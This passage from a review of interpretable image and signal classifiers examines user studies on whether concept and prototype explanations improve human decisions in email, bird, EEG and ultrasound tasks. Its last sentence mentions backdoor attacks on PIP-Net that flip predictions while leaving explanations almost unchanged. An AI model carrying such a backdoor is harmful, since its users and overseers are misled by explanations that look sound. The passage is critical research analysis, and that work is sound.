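Bogani and colleagues attribute the contrast to the unfamiliar task and the clearer concepts. Differences between the two heads may also have contributed. The sparrow model used six concepts chosen because they differ between the two species. Given the recorded labels for these concepts, its head classified all 59 test photographs correctly, compared with 81.4% accuracy for the whole model. The recorded labels would have raised the email model's accuracy only from 92.3% to about 93%, so even perfect corrections could do little for it.

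### Whether concepts improve decisions

The table shows how often each group gave the right answer. A person who always accepted the model's label would have scored 80%.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In the email study, all three kinds of support helped significantly. In the bird study, the two groups with concepts did significantly better than people without help, while the group with only the label did not. The differences between the three supported groups were small enough to be due to chance in both studies, so these results do not establish that concepts are better than a label alone.

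The case for editable concepts depends on leaving out the 30 people in the bird study who never edited any. The remaining 56 were 86% accurate, significantly better than the 79% with the label alone. But people who use an optional feature may be more attentive to begin with. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement for emails, but their supplement shows some improvement there too. Leaving out the inactive participants raised the odds ratio for a correct classification, compared with no support, from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 for birds.

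The instructions are another possible reason for the gain. Both concept groups, unlike the other two groups, read descriptions of the six features and learned which class each one indicates. A participant could have used these descriptions to choose a class and ignored the model's concept scores. Giving the same descriptions to all four groups would show whether the scores add anything.

The effect on reliance was mixed. When the email model was wrong, people who saw its concepts but could not edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. For birds, seeing the concepts did not have this benefit. The published averages imply that unaided participants correctly classified roughly 70% of the birds the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people with the label, 50% with concepts and 60% with editable concepts. None of these differences was significant.

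Concept errors may also have led people to reject correct predictions. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people who could not edit the concepts seemed less likely to follow a correct prediction when more of its concepts were wrong, while people who could edit them showed no such tendency. The evidence is weak because no photograph had more than two concept errors. Both groups reported similar trust in the model.

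These were favourable conditions for a CBM. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that showed all the relevant body parts, checked the concept labels by hand and used only two classes. They also excluded 38% of the people recruited for the bird study, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of those who failed were in the group without help, so the people left in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the help look less useful than it was.

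### A prototype model for brain recordings

In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a prototype network with medical staff. The network classifies electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of brain activity from intensive care as seizures, one of four seizure-like patterns, or "other". Its head compares each 50-second recording with 45 stored ones. Fifteen of the stored recordings fall between two classes, such as one that experts might call either a seizure or one of the seizure-like patterns.

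Eight people completed the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them EEG experts. They classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model and once without. Average accuracy was 47% without it and 71% with it.

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, lists each person's results. All eight people did better with the model, by 11 to 39 points. Three of them used it in the first session, so practice cannot explain the gain. However, the recordings were easier than typical ones because the researchers chose examples on which experts largely agreed.

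The study does not establish whether the explanation helped, because users with the model switched on saw a similar stored recording and a bar chart of the class probabilities on the same screen. They could have improved just by choosing the most probable class. No group saw the chart alone, and the paper does not give the model's own accuracy on the 100 recordings, which would show whether users did better than they would have by always choosing that class. In the survey afterwards, one user wrote, "It is useful to have the probabilities". Another thought the model was worst at finding comparable recordings.

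Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the users also outperformed people in an earlier study who had a similar black box. This is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because other differences between the studies could account for the gap. The interpretable model was slightly more accurate than the black box it was built from, which could help users whether or not they looked at the stored recordings.

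Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that only the final steps of their model are interpretable. A clinician still has to infer how much each property, such as the height or spacing of the waves, counts towards similarity.

### Separating the prediction from the explanation

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) used a design that can separate the effect of a model's explanations from the effect of its predictions. Ten sonographers estimated gestational age from ultrasound images in three stages: first alone, then with a prototype model's predictions, then with its explanations as well. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clinicians' confidence rose, but their trust and reliance did not change significantly, and some did worse. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed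 a modest benefit.

Few studies test explanations with people. In their survey of prototype models for medical images, Le and colleagues found only two that did. Of the 101 papers they analysed in detail, 26 offered explanations based on parts of images or on earlier cases, and four of those 26 checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

Other clinical research suggests that the prediction often matters more than the explanation, or that the kind of explanation matters. In a case study, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a graph of the system's predictions over five-second windows was enough to win doctors' trust, although the developers had expected them to want technical explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists benefited more from explanations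 that pointed to features of the image in front of them than from prototypes.

### Helpful explanations that misdescribe the model

An explanation can help users without accurately describing the model. The sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues accidentally provides an example, because they renamed some concepts to make them easier to understand. One score came from a detector trained on labels for a brown crown, but participants saw it as "crested head", described as a small tuft of feathers. Another came from labels for nape colour and appeared as "warm-coloured eyebrow". The crown detector was poor even when judged against its original labels. On test photographs, it found only 30% of the brown crowns, and half of its detections were wrong.

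The groups that saw these explanations still did better than people without help. The benefit may have come from the other four concepts, which had more accurate names, but it did not require every name to be right. BagNet's heat maps, by contrast, are exact, but people could barely use them.

A stricter experiment would give one group the model's real explanations and another group equally plausible ones unrelated to the model's calculation. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would not come from transparency. None of these studies made this comparison.

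False explanations can also do harm. In a simulated clinical setting, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations written in ordinary language made clinicians rely far too much on the system's advice. Explanations were most useful when their correctness matched that of the advice, so that wrong advice came with a visibly wrong explanation. A readable head cannot guarantee this, since the backdoor attacks on PIP-Net could flip the prediction while leaving the explanation almost unchanged.
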